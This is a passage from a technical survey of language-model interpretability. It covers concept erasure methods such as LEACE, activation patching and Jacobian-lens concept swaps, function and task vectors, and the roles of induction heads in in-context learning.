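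By contrast, removing information about phrase boundaries slightly raised BERT's word-prediction accuracy, from 94.00% to 94.21%. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.12% accuracy, compared with 59.25% for guessing, but BERT's output layer seems not to have used this information. Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT might use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

These experiments removed too much. For fine-grained parts of speech, null-space projection took out 585 of BERT's 768 dimensions. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the tests with more precise methods. Accuracy without removal was again 94.12%.

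| Property | Method | Directions removed | Accuracy | Accuracy with random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine parts of speech | Null-space projection | 765 | 14.6% | 4.86% |
| Fine parts of speech | Mean projection | 45 | 65.39% | 93.85% |
| Fine parts of speech | LEACE | 45 | 70.96% | 94.01% |
| Coarse parts of speech | Null-space projection | 240 | 72.95% | 90.21% |
| Coarse parts of speech | Mean projection | 12 | 86.87% | 94.05% |
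| Coarse parts of speech | LEACE | 12 | 90.18% | 93.95% |

For fine parts of speech, removing 765 random directions did even more damage than null-space projection, so that experiment doesn't show whether BERT uses the property. Mean projection and LEACE pass this control and give much smaller estimates of the property's importance. For coarse parts of speech, accuracy fell by 21 points with null-space projection, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE.

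Precise methods also make it possible to erase a concept from every layer, which Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE to one layer at a time, using activations already changed by the edits to earlier layers, because maps fitted to the unedited model might miss part of the concept. Scrubbing parts of speech from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An orthogonal projection that also reaches zero covariance, but with a larger edit, raised the loss to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 from predicting tokens by their frequency alone. A researcher who used only this projection would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

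Erasing a concept doesn't always reduce a model's accuracy. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026), erasing negation from layer 6 of BERT reduced accuracy on an inference test from 59% to 45.7%. But averaged over the deep layers, erasure slightly improved accuracy, because at some layers it also removed a misleading pattern.

### Nonlinear readers

A nonlinear classifier can still detect a concept when the two groups have equal average readings. If one group's readings are −1 or 1, the other's are −3 or 3, and both average 0, squaring the readings separates the groups. A transformer's MLP blocks may be able to do something similar. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment with GloVe, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after 35 rounds of projection.

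Methods designed to stop nonlinear classifiers have also often failed. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) report in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that, after the best earlier method was applied to each BERT dataset, nonlinear classifiers still predicted gender or race with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of encoders to reduce a measure of statistical dependence that is zero only if the representation and the concept are independent. It brought the accuracy of nonlinear classifiers close to chance, but sometimes removed much of the other information in the representation.

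*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reduced this side effect with an autoencoder. The encoder produces the erased representation, and the decoder reconstructs the original activation from that representation and the concept's label. Since the decoder receives the label separately, the encoder doesn't need to store it, and a penalty discourages the encoder from doing so. With BERT, accuracy at predicting gender fell to about 56%, roughly chance, while accuracy at predicting profession stayed at about 74%, compared with 56 to 61% for Obliviator. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, profession accuracy was about 81%, but gender accuracy was still around 63%.

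Simai and colleagues proved that erasure is complete if reconstruction is perfect and the representation is independent of the concept, but training doesn't guarantee either. Both groups also tested their representations with newly trained classifiers. Their results show how much information can survive erasure, but not how BERT itself would behave without gender. Belrose and colleagues suspect that a general solution is infeasible, because in the worst case an activation could contain the concept in encrypted form. Hidden but recoverable information is also a problem for unlearning (discussed in the section on weight edits).

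### Recovery and compensation in later layers

A concept erased from one layer can reappear in the next. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. They lost 17 to 46 points after removal from the upper layers. The pattern reversed with masked words, and after removal from layer 2, accuracy did not recover well in any later layer. Later layers may rebuild the property from nonlinear traces or from correlated information that the projection left in place. Possible responses include scrubbing every layer and clamping, which the next section describes.

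Later components can also compensate for the loss without restoring the concept. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer partly compensated. This looks like a repair mechanism, which would be surprising in models trained without any parts disabled.

Ahmad and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. Suppose one neuron adds 10 to the right answer's score, and a later neuron takes that output as input and subtracts 3. Removing the first neuron's signal takes away the 10 but also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 7. The later neuron's weights are unchanged, but it seems to have compensated for the removal.

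To test this, they had four models, one each from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the dose λ applied to these neurons and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the right verdict. For doses between −1 and 1, the contributions roughly followed a line:

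contribution = b + γλ

A repair mechanism that switched on only after damage would produce a bend instead of a straight line. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two other doses fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model). The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 components. It was negative for 52 of these, so they oppose the signal in normal operation and oppose it less when it weakens.

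The proportion of opposing components may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose output vectors promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. They studied individual neurons and similar small components in this task, and attention heads in one GPT-2 circuit, so compensation between whole attention layers could have additional causes. The effect of removing a component is a net effect, which can understate the component's contribution.

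### Correlated concepts

Erasure is hardest to interpret when the concept is correlated with something the model should keep. Suppose that a dataset has equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, and that 80% of the nurses and 20% of the surgeons are women. Let the activation be (w, g), where w is +1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons, and g is +1 for women and −1 for men. The difference of means between women and men is (1.2, 2), because women are more often nurses. LEACE turns the activation into (w − 0.6g, 0), with these values for the first entry:

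| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Surgeons | −1.6 | −0.4 |

The average for all women is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 0, and the average for all men is also 0, so the erasure meets its definition. But among nurses alone, a threshold at 1 separates women from men perfectly. Female nurses and male surgeons, the two largest groups, are now 0.8 apart, whereas their professions used to separate them by 2. With some noise, a classifier would confuse these two groups more often than before.

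He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is unavoidable when the task and the concept are correlated. No edit can then hide the concept from linear classifiers both in the whole dataset and within each task group without removing all linear information about the task. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) modifies LEACE to keep the activation's covariance with the task label, so by He and colleagues' theorem the concept must remain linearly readable within at least one task group.

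An alternative is to hide the concept only within groups. Ravfogel et al. approximated this by training each round's gender classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession. He et al. derived a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within every task group. In the example, this version returns (w, 0), which preserves profession completely. Anyone who knows the profession can still guess the gender correctly 80% of the time, but seeing the activation doesn't improve their guess.

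They tested both versions on image models, including models of chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube. After ordinary LEACE, a classifier trained to detect the tube did worse than a guess based on the diagnosis alone, so a standard check would have found no leak. But the tube was still detectable among images with the same diagnosis. The new version recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost with LEACE and kept the leakage within a preset margin of LEACE's. The guarantees of both methods hold only for the data used to fit them.

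## Swapping one concept for another as a causal test

A model can get worse at a task for many reasons, so a drop in accuracy after erasure is weak evidence of what the erased direction did. A swap tests a more specific prediction. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider. If it stores "spider" along one direction and "ant" along another, exchanging the two should change the answer from 8 to 6. General damage to the model would rarely produce 6. Adding "ant" without removing "spider" is a less clean test because the activation then represents both animals.

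### Patching activations between runs

Swaps developed from activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with an example:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one component, such as an attention head or the residual stream at one layer.
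2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the saved one.
3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If it does, the component carries information that matters for recalling the location. But the saved activation brings along everything else that differs between the two runs. Subspace patching copies only the reading along a chosen unit direction v:

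h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

Here h_A is the saved activation and h_B is the activation from the second run. The swap changes the reading along v to v·h_A and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged.

Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues, finds v by gradient descent. The experimenter chooses the output that a patch should produce, and training adjusts v to make patches along it produce that output. Makelov and colleagues used the method on GPT-2 Small with prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model correctly completes with "Mary". Earlier work had found that some attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to attend to the other name. The researchers trained a direction so that patching from a prompt with the names in the opposite order would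 make the model answer "John". In the residual stream after layer 8, patching along this direction changed the answer in 74.8% of cases.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patched runs that give the predicted output. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) reports values of around 85% for Alpaca, a fine-tuned Llama model, on a simple reasoning task, even with test data unlike the training data.

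### The Jacobian lens swap

The Jacobian lens supplies a direction for every vocabulary token, so an experimenter can swap two concepts without a second run or a trained direction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* exchanges a source token s and a target token t as follows:

1. Put their lens vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix, V = [v_s v_t].
2. Compute c = V†h, where V† is the pseudoinverse of V. The two entries, c_s and c_t, are the amounts of v_s and v_t in the activation.
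3. Exchange the two entries to get σ(c).
4. Replace h with h + V(σ(c) − c).

For example, let v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2.6, 0.8, 2). The inner products of h with the two vectors are 2.6 and 2.2, but the pseudoinverse gives the coefficients c = (2, 1), since 2v_s + v_t = (2.6, 0.8, 0). Swapping the coefficients changes the activation to (2.2, 1.6, 2). The third entry stays the same because both vectors are zero there.

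Multiplying out step 4 gives a simpler form:

h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

The edit is therefore small when the activation contains little of the source concept, and it does nothing when the two amounts are equal.

The lens vectors come from an average over positions. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) explains that position therefore matters only when someone uses the vectors to read or intervene. The default is to intervene at every token position and every chosen layer, because attention heads could copy the old concept back from any position that kept it.

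### From soccer to rugby

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When they removed the "Soccer" component and added an equal amount of "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". This edit is the same as the exchange above if the activation initially contains no "Rugby" component.

Swapping one concept's direction for another's tests whether these directions affect the model's answer or only track its computation. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the second possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. The swap changed the answer, which is evidence against that possibility. But the lens vector for "Rugby" is constructed to make the model more likely to say "Rugby", so some success was to be expected.

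The researchers also tested whether other directions that encode the same concept would work equally well. They first computed a vector for each concept without the lens, by recording the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then approximated each vector by a combination of 16 lens vectors with non-negative weights. This split the vector into a lens component, which accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of its variance, and a remainder.

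They repeated the swap with each part, the lens component and the remainder, choosing targets from the same category that were not already among the model's ten most likely answers. Swapping along the lens component put the target in the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder and 88% for pure lens vectors. All the edits were the same size, so the lens component has far more effect than the remainder for a given amount of change. In an unedited activation, however, the lens component is much shorter than the remainder.

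Even the remainder's 5% might depend on the lens directions, because later layers could work out the concept from the remainder and write it along them. The researchers tested this by clamping. They swapped along the remainder while holding the relevant lens coordinates, at every position and layer, at their values from the unedited run. If V now contains all the vectors to hold fixed and c⁰ their original amounts, this amounts to

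h + V(c⁰ − V†h)

With the clamp in place, the remainder had no effect, but this result is weaker than it looks. In the last few layers, the lens vector for "Rugby" is nearly the same as the unembedding vector used to compute the score for "Rugby", so a clamp there would largely prevent that answer whatever route the information took.

### Swaps inside multi-step reasoning

Swapping a concept that the model uses but does not say avoids this problem. In the spider example, "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6, as predicted. On 50 similar two-step questions, swapping in a random concept from the same category changed the model's top answer to the predicted one in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

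The researchers repeated the test of the two components on 90 two-step questions. For each unstated concept, they averaged activations over prompts that implied it in different ways and subtracted the average for all the concepts. The lens component, now made from 25 vectors, accounted for about 10 to 15% of the variance.

| What they swapped | Naming a chosen item: target in top five | Two-step questions: predicted answer first |
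|---|---|---|
| Pure lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Lens component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, lens coordinates clamped | 0% | 6% |

The clamp, which holds the intermediate concept fixed (for example, China when the answer is "Beijing"), is more informative here. The fall from 28% to 6% suggests that the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the concept along the lens directions.

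The vector for "spider" might contain some of the vector for "8", which would be a confound because the swap would then change the answer directly. In that case, the swap should take effect at the same depth as a swap of "8" for "6". In Sonnet 4.5, however, swaps of intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of answers.

Arithmetic provides an even clearer case. Sonnet 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 by going through 21 and 42 to reach 49. Swapping 42 for 63 made 70 (63 + 7) more likely, while swapping 21 for 63 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) more likely. The same number led to different answers depending on which step it replaced. A vector that simply promoted one answer could not do this. Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" also changed the answer to 70. Swapping the 4 or the 17 did almost nothing, so the first addition apparently doesn't use the lens directions.

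A swap can also affect words the model writes before it names the concept. Sonnet 4.5 ended a couplet with "the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" at the start of the line. After the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended with "the morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

If several computations use the same representation, one swap should change all of their results. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. But in a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the predicted answer. Doubling the strength of the edits raised this to 101. Country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, and number-word swaps in none. Failures were most common when the source concept was weak in the lens. This fits the formula, in which a small c_s produces a small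 edit.

Other failures show which computations do not use the lens directions. With the "Spanish" direction swapped for the "French" one, Sonnet 4.5 said that a Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it still noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. The model evidently has information about the language outside these directions, which the swap left intact.

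Lens vectors exist only for single tokens, so the researchers built vectors for multi-token words by averaging activations from passages that end just before the word would appear, then correcting for the covariance. Replacing the "Tchaikovsky" vector with the "Beethoven" vector changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German.

The results from Qwen 3.6 27B are less clear. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda reports only a weak positive effect from swapping concepts the model was about to name. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. The vector for "Paris" might be roughly the vector for "France" plus a direction for capital cities, so a model could combine the two in parallel without first working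 out the country. Swapping "France" would then change the answer even without an intermediate step. Nanda thinks this explanation is unlikely for Claude because of the difference in depth. Nanda also expects errors in the lens vectors to matter more for interventions than for reading, because an intervention adds the error to the activation.

### Dormant pathways

A patch can produce the predicted output even if the model does not normally use the direction. Makelov and colleagues show this with a tiny network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0.

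Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the unit vector (1, 1, 0)/√2. The readings are 5/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. Yet the third unit, which normally carries the signal, hasn't changed. The readings differ only because of the first unit, but patching along this direction also activates the second, which changes the output.

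Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. An MLP block there has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 entries of the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations have no effect on its output. Distributed alignment search found a direction in the layer 8 MLP that reduced the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John" by 46.7%, whereas patching all the neurons slightly widened the gap. The MLP's output matrix maps part of this direction to zero, so that part has no effect by itself, but removing it lowered the reduction to 13.5%. Removing the ineffective part made much less difference to the direction trained in the residual stream. That direction reduced the gap by 140.7% before the removal, which reverses the model's preference on average, and by 127.5% afterward.

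Wu and colleagues reply that such cases reflect how networks represent information and are not illusions. They also note that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a consistent shift of about half the gap is still significant, because three such components together would change the answer.

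Wu and colleagues also argue that the check can reject a good direction. In the tiny network, the third unit carries the signal, so (0, 0, 1) is a good direction. The part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along this part alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, while patching along the full direction raises it to 5. But they do not rescale this part to unit length, as the patching formula requires. With rescaling, the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) and the output is 5, so the good direction passes. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because the part of it that affects the output points the same way as the good direction's. The check therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, which leaves some doubt about it, though not for the reason Wu and colleagues give.

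The Jacobian lens swap is less exposed to this objection than distributed alignment search, because it acts on the residual stream and its vectors are not trained to produce the answers that the test predicts. The arithmetic problem also provides independent evidence, this time in Opus 4.5, where the researchers changed the intermediate values using differences between average activations instead of lens vectors. Changing 21 affected the answer at around 71% of the model's depth and changing 42 at around 79%, the same depths at which the lens had shown each number. If the changes had worked through a dormant pathway, there would be no obvious reason for the depths to match.

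### Maps that are too flexible

Distributed alignment search is part of a framework called causal abstraction. In this framework, a network implements an algorithm if some map translates its activations into the algorithm's variables so that swapping activations has the same effect as swapping the corresponding variables. Most studies use linear maps, but the definition doesn't require them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if any map is allowed.

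If an activation still identifies the input, a flexible enough map could recover the input, compute the algorithm's variables itself, and then choose an activation that makes the network give the predicted output. Every swap would succeed, even though the map rather than the network had computed the variables. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks revealed a similar problem with probes that can memorise their labels.

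A swap along two fixed vectors leaves much less room for this, so its successes are informative, but its failures are ambiguous. When none of the 48 swaps of number words worked, Anthropic's researchers could not tell whether Claude handles small numbers outside the lens directions or represents them along directions that the lens vectors miss. A more flexible map might make these swaps succeed, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much added accuracy justifies a more complex map.

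## Function vectors: directions that trigger a task

Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes a concept the model uses but leaves the task the same. A vector in the residual stream can also determine the task. Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Given "hot → cold, up → down, day → night, dark →", a capable model continues with "light". If an experimenter saves a suitable vector from this run and inserts it into a run on "big →", the model can answer "small", although nothing in the new prompt indicates that the task is to give an opposite.

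Task vectors and function vectors are supposed to start a computation, so the same antonym vector has to produce "small" for "big" and "wet" for "dry". Researchers therefore test each vector on many queries with different answers. A vector that merely encoded the answer "cold" would make that word more likely whatever the query. If a vector carried only the concept of opposites, a probe might detect from it that the prompt is about opposites, but the vector might have little effect on the output.

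### Task vectors: copying one activation

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that in-context learning has two stages. Earlier layers compress the examples S into a vector θ, and later layers apply θ to the query x:

output = f(x; θ(S))

They tested this by separating the stages:

1. Give the model examples such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", followed by a dummy query, "Plum →". The dummy prevents θ from containing information about the real query.
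2. Save the activation at the last arrow after layer L.
3. Run the model on "Corn →" alone, and replace the arrow's activation after layer L with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and check whether the answer is "Yellow".

The copy overwrites everything at the arrow's position, so the later layers have to fetch the query from the position of "Corn" through attention.

Hendel and colleagues tested the procedure on 18 tasks with one-token answers, including translation, plurals and capital cities, using LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With the best layer for each model, the procedure kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. Without examples or a task vector, the models reached only 10 to 20% of that accuracy.

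The vector could also override examples of another task. When the prompt contained examples of picking the last item of a list, LLaMA 7B picked the last item 95% of the time. After the researchers inserted a vector for picking the first item, the model picked the first item 78% of the time, even though the prompt still contained the original examples.

### Function vectors: summing attention heads

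A whole activation contains more than the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry the task and built a vector from their outputs alone. For each head a and task t:

1. Run the model on many prompts with ten correct examples, and average the head's output at the last token. Call this average ā_t.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, as in "hot → night, up → cold, day → down, dark →", so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
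3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt twice, once normally and once with the head's output replaced by ā_t.
4. Subtract the probability of the correct answer in the normal run from its probability in the altered run. This is the head's causal effect.

They averaged the effects over tasks and prompts and kept the heads with the largest averages. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, they kept 10 of 448 heads. The function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

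v_t = Σ ā_t, summed over the chosen heads

Todd and colleagues added this sum to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the model. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, translation into French, past tenses and plurals.

| Model and edit | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no edit | 39.1% | 5.5% |
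| GPT-J, average activation added | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J, function vector added | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no edit | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B, function vector added | 96.5% | 83.8% |

The test included only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples, so 57.5% is the share of those correct answers that the vector restored. Adding the average of the whole activation worked much less well than adding the ten heads' outputs. This doesn't contradict Hendel and colleagues' result, because they replaced the activation, while Todd and colleagues added to it.

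Function vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After "The word 'x' means", GPT-J produced the antonym of x 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% with it. The French vector came from one-word examples, but it sometimes made the model write the rest of the sentence in French.

### Why a fixed vector can produce antonyms

A function vector looks like the offset that turns "king" into "queen" in word-vector arithmetic, but no such offset can produce antonyms. Todd and colleagues point out that an offset v would have to satisfy both

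hot + v = cold and cold + v = hot

Adding the equations gives 2v = 0, so "hot" and "cold" would have the same vector.

A fixed vector added just before the unembedding has the same problem, because it shifts each token's score by the same amount for every query, normalisation aside. If the model would otherwise repeat the query, giving the antonym requires raising the score for "cold" relative to "hot" when the query is "hot" and lowering it when the query is "cold". A fixed vector added earlier can have different effects on different queries, because nonlinear layers combine it with the query. This fits the finding that function vectors work best in the early and middle layers and have almost no effect in the late ones.

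Todd and colleagues also tested whether function vectors work by promoting likely answers. When they applied the unembedding to the vector for plurals, the top tokens were plural nouns such as "cards" and "stocks". The antonym vector gave words like "lesser" and "negate", which suggest opposition but don't answer most queries. They then trained new vectors to match the original vectors' probabilities for the top 100 tokens. On antonyms, the original vector reached 48.2% accuracy and the new one 4.8%. Matching probabilities over the whole vocabulary raised the new vector's accuracy to 39.6% on antonyms, but on capital cities it reached only 29.0%, compared with 83.2% for the original. A function vector therefore contains information that these token probabilities do not capture.

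### Adding and subtracting tasks

If selecting a word and transforming it are separate parts of a task, it should be possible to recombine them. For the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", Todd and colleagues built a vector for giving the capital of the last country from three other tasks:

last capital = last item + first capital − first item

The subtraction should cancel the instruction to use the first item and leave the instruction to give an item's capital. Adding the vector for copying the last item should then make the model give the capital of France.

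The table compares this composed vector in GPT-J with a vector extracted directly from examples of the combined task, and with putting ten examples in the prompt. Here the researchers counted all queries, including those the model got wrong when given examples.

| Operation on the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Capitalise the word | 91% | 64% | 76% |
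| Capital city | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Give the first letter as a capital | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Company that makes a product | 35% | 30% | 41% |

The composed vector beat the extracted one on every task except translation. It also beat ten examples on three tasks, including the capital-city task, where it did nearly twice as well. The antonym task is weak evidence about composition, because the model was poor at it even with examples. Past tenses and plurals are clearer failures. With examples, the model could do both combined tasks about 90% of the time, but the composed vector restored less than a third of that accuracy. Vector arithmetic on tasks can therefore work, but it is unreliable, and we can't tell in advance from the three component vectors whether a combination will succeed.

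### Relations as shifts

Some relations do work much like word-vector arithmetic. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) applied the logit lens to the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium as it answered questions about capitals. In one example, "Poland" was the top token in the middle layers before the MLP block at layer 19 replaced it with "Warsaw".

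They saved that block's output and tested it in a prompt that didn't mention capitals, "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model would normally continue with "China", but when they replaced the outputs of the last six MLP blocks with the saved vector, "Beijing" became the top token. The vector came from a question about Poland, so it couldn't simply have contained the answer.

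The effect was weaker on average. Across countries, the vector moved the correct capital from about tenth place to about third, and into first place in 21.3% of cases. Similar vectors put the correct word first in 53.5% of cases for uppercasing and 7.8% for past tenses. The vector had no real effect for 37% of countries, which was the most common failure. Merullo and colleagues found this mechanism only for one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital.

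These MLP vectors act late, after the country has become the top token, and are closer to one step of looking up the capital. Function vectors act early and are closer to an instruction to do the lookup, which later layers then carry out.

### Relations that need a matrix

A shift can't handle many-to-one relations well, because it preserves the difference between any two inputs: (s₁ + b) − (s₂ + b) = s₁ − s₂. Suppose the first entry of a musician's vector encodes the instrument and the second the birthplace. Two trumpeters, (1, 3) and (1, −2), should both lead to "trumpet", but any shift leaves them 5 apart. A matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) maps both to (1, 0) by discarding the birthplace.

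Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, therefore approximated relations with a matrix and a shift:

R(s) = βWs + b

Here s is the activation at the last token of the subject, such as "Miles Davis". R(s) predicts the final state from which the model names the object, such as "trumpet". W is the average Jacobian over eight examples of the relation, b is an average shift, and β is a constant that corrects W's tendency to underestimate changes. The Jacobian lens also averages derivatives, but over general text instead of examples of one relation.

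They tested 47 relations in GPT-J. For almost half, the map gave the same top token as the full model for over 60% of subjects. A shift alone did worse in every category, from facts to grammar. The map could also guide interventions. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they used a pseudoinverse of W to calculate how the subject's activation should change:

Δs = W†(o′ − o)

where o and o′ are the final states for "trumpet" and "guitar". Such edits were most successful for relations that the map predicted well.

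For some relations, no linear method worked well. GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear map matched its answers for more than 6% of them. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible names to encode linearly at one layer. The rarity of company-CEO pairs in training data may be another reason.

How much the matrix and the shift each contribute also depends on the relation. For word forms such as plurals, *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that a matrix alone did nearly as well as a matrix with a shift. A matrix can also be applied before ordinary addition. An activation for "boat" contains its spelling and its rhyme with "coat" as well as its meaning, and *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) reports that analogies work much better after a matrix built from certain attention heads' weights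 has extracted the meaning.

### Which heads carry the task

Before function vectors, induction heads were the leading explanation of in-context learning. After a sequence "A B … A", this kind of attention head looks back at B and makes the model more likely to predict B next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads play a major role in in-context learning, including in large models. But literal copying can't explain the antonym task, because "light" appears nowhere in the prompt.

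*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

Yin and Steinhardt ranked attention heads by how strongly they copy in repeated random sequences and by Todd and colleagues' measure of causal effect. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both measures, and in the rest the two top groups overlapped by 5 to 15%. But the function vector heads scored higher on the copying measure than about 90 to 95% of all heads.

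This correlation had confounded earlier experiments. When Yin and Steinhardt disabled induction heads by replacing their outputs with averages, accuracy on tasks with ten examples fell. When they disabled only the induction heads that were not also top function vector heads, accuracy in models with over a billion parameters fell about as much as when they disabled random heads. Disabling function vector heads that were not induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

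The older work had also measured in-context learning differently, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In most of the larger models, induction heads mattered more for that measure. The two lines of research disagreed partly because they used "in-context learning" to mean different abilities.

The order in which the two kinds of head develop during training suggests that they are connected. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many function vector heads began as induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that learning to copy helps models learn the more effective function vector mechanism. They also consider that the same heads might do both jobs, but this would not explain why heads that do little copying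 matter so much.

### Task and format

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, asked whether the heads that start a computation also represent its concept abstractly. They presented seven relations, including antonyms and causes, as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. For the same relation, function vectors from open questions were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice questions.

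They then used a different criterion, selecting heads whose outputs are similar for prompts with the same relation, whatever the format. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. In each of the four models, none of the five best heads by this criterion was among the five with the largest causal effects.

In one example, Llama 3.1 70B received a prompt that mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with "salty →". Without steering, it favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%.

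- The function vector from open English questions raised "sweet" by 56 percentage points.
- The one from French questions promoted the beginnings of French words instead.
- The one from multiple-choice questions raised an opening bracket by 53 points.
- The three concept vectors raised "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points.

Concept vectors were more consistent across formats, but they usually had smaller effects than a function vector from the matching format, and almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples. They seem to encode the concept but not to be enough to trigger the task.

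Smaller changes in wording matter less. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) moved vectors between eight English templates, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". For the tasks that worked best, accuracy fell by less than 10 points. Some of the vectors worked even though the logit lens did not show the correct answer at any layer (see the next section).

### Differences between models

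The original studies covered only a few model families. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on 11 tasks and up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They counted how many combinations of model and task reached at least 90% of the accuracy the model achieved with five examples.

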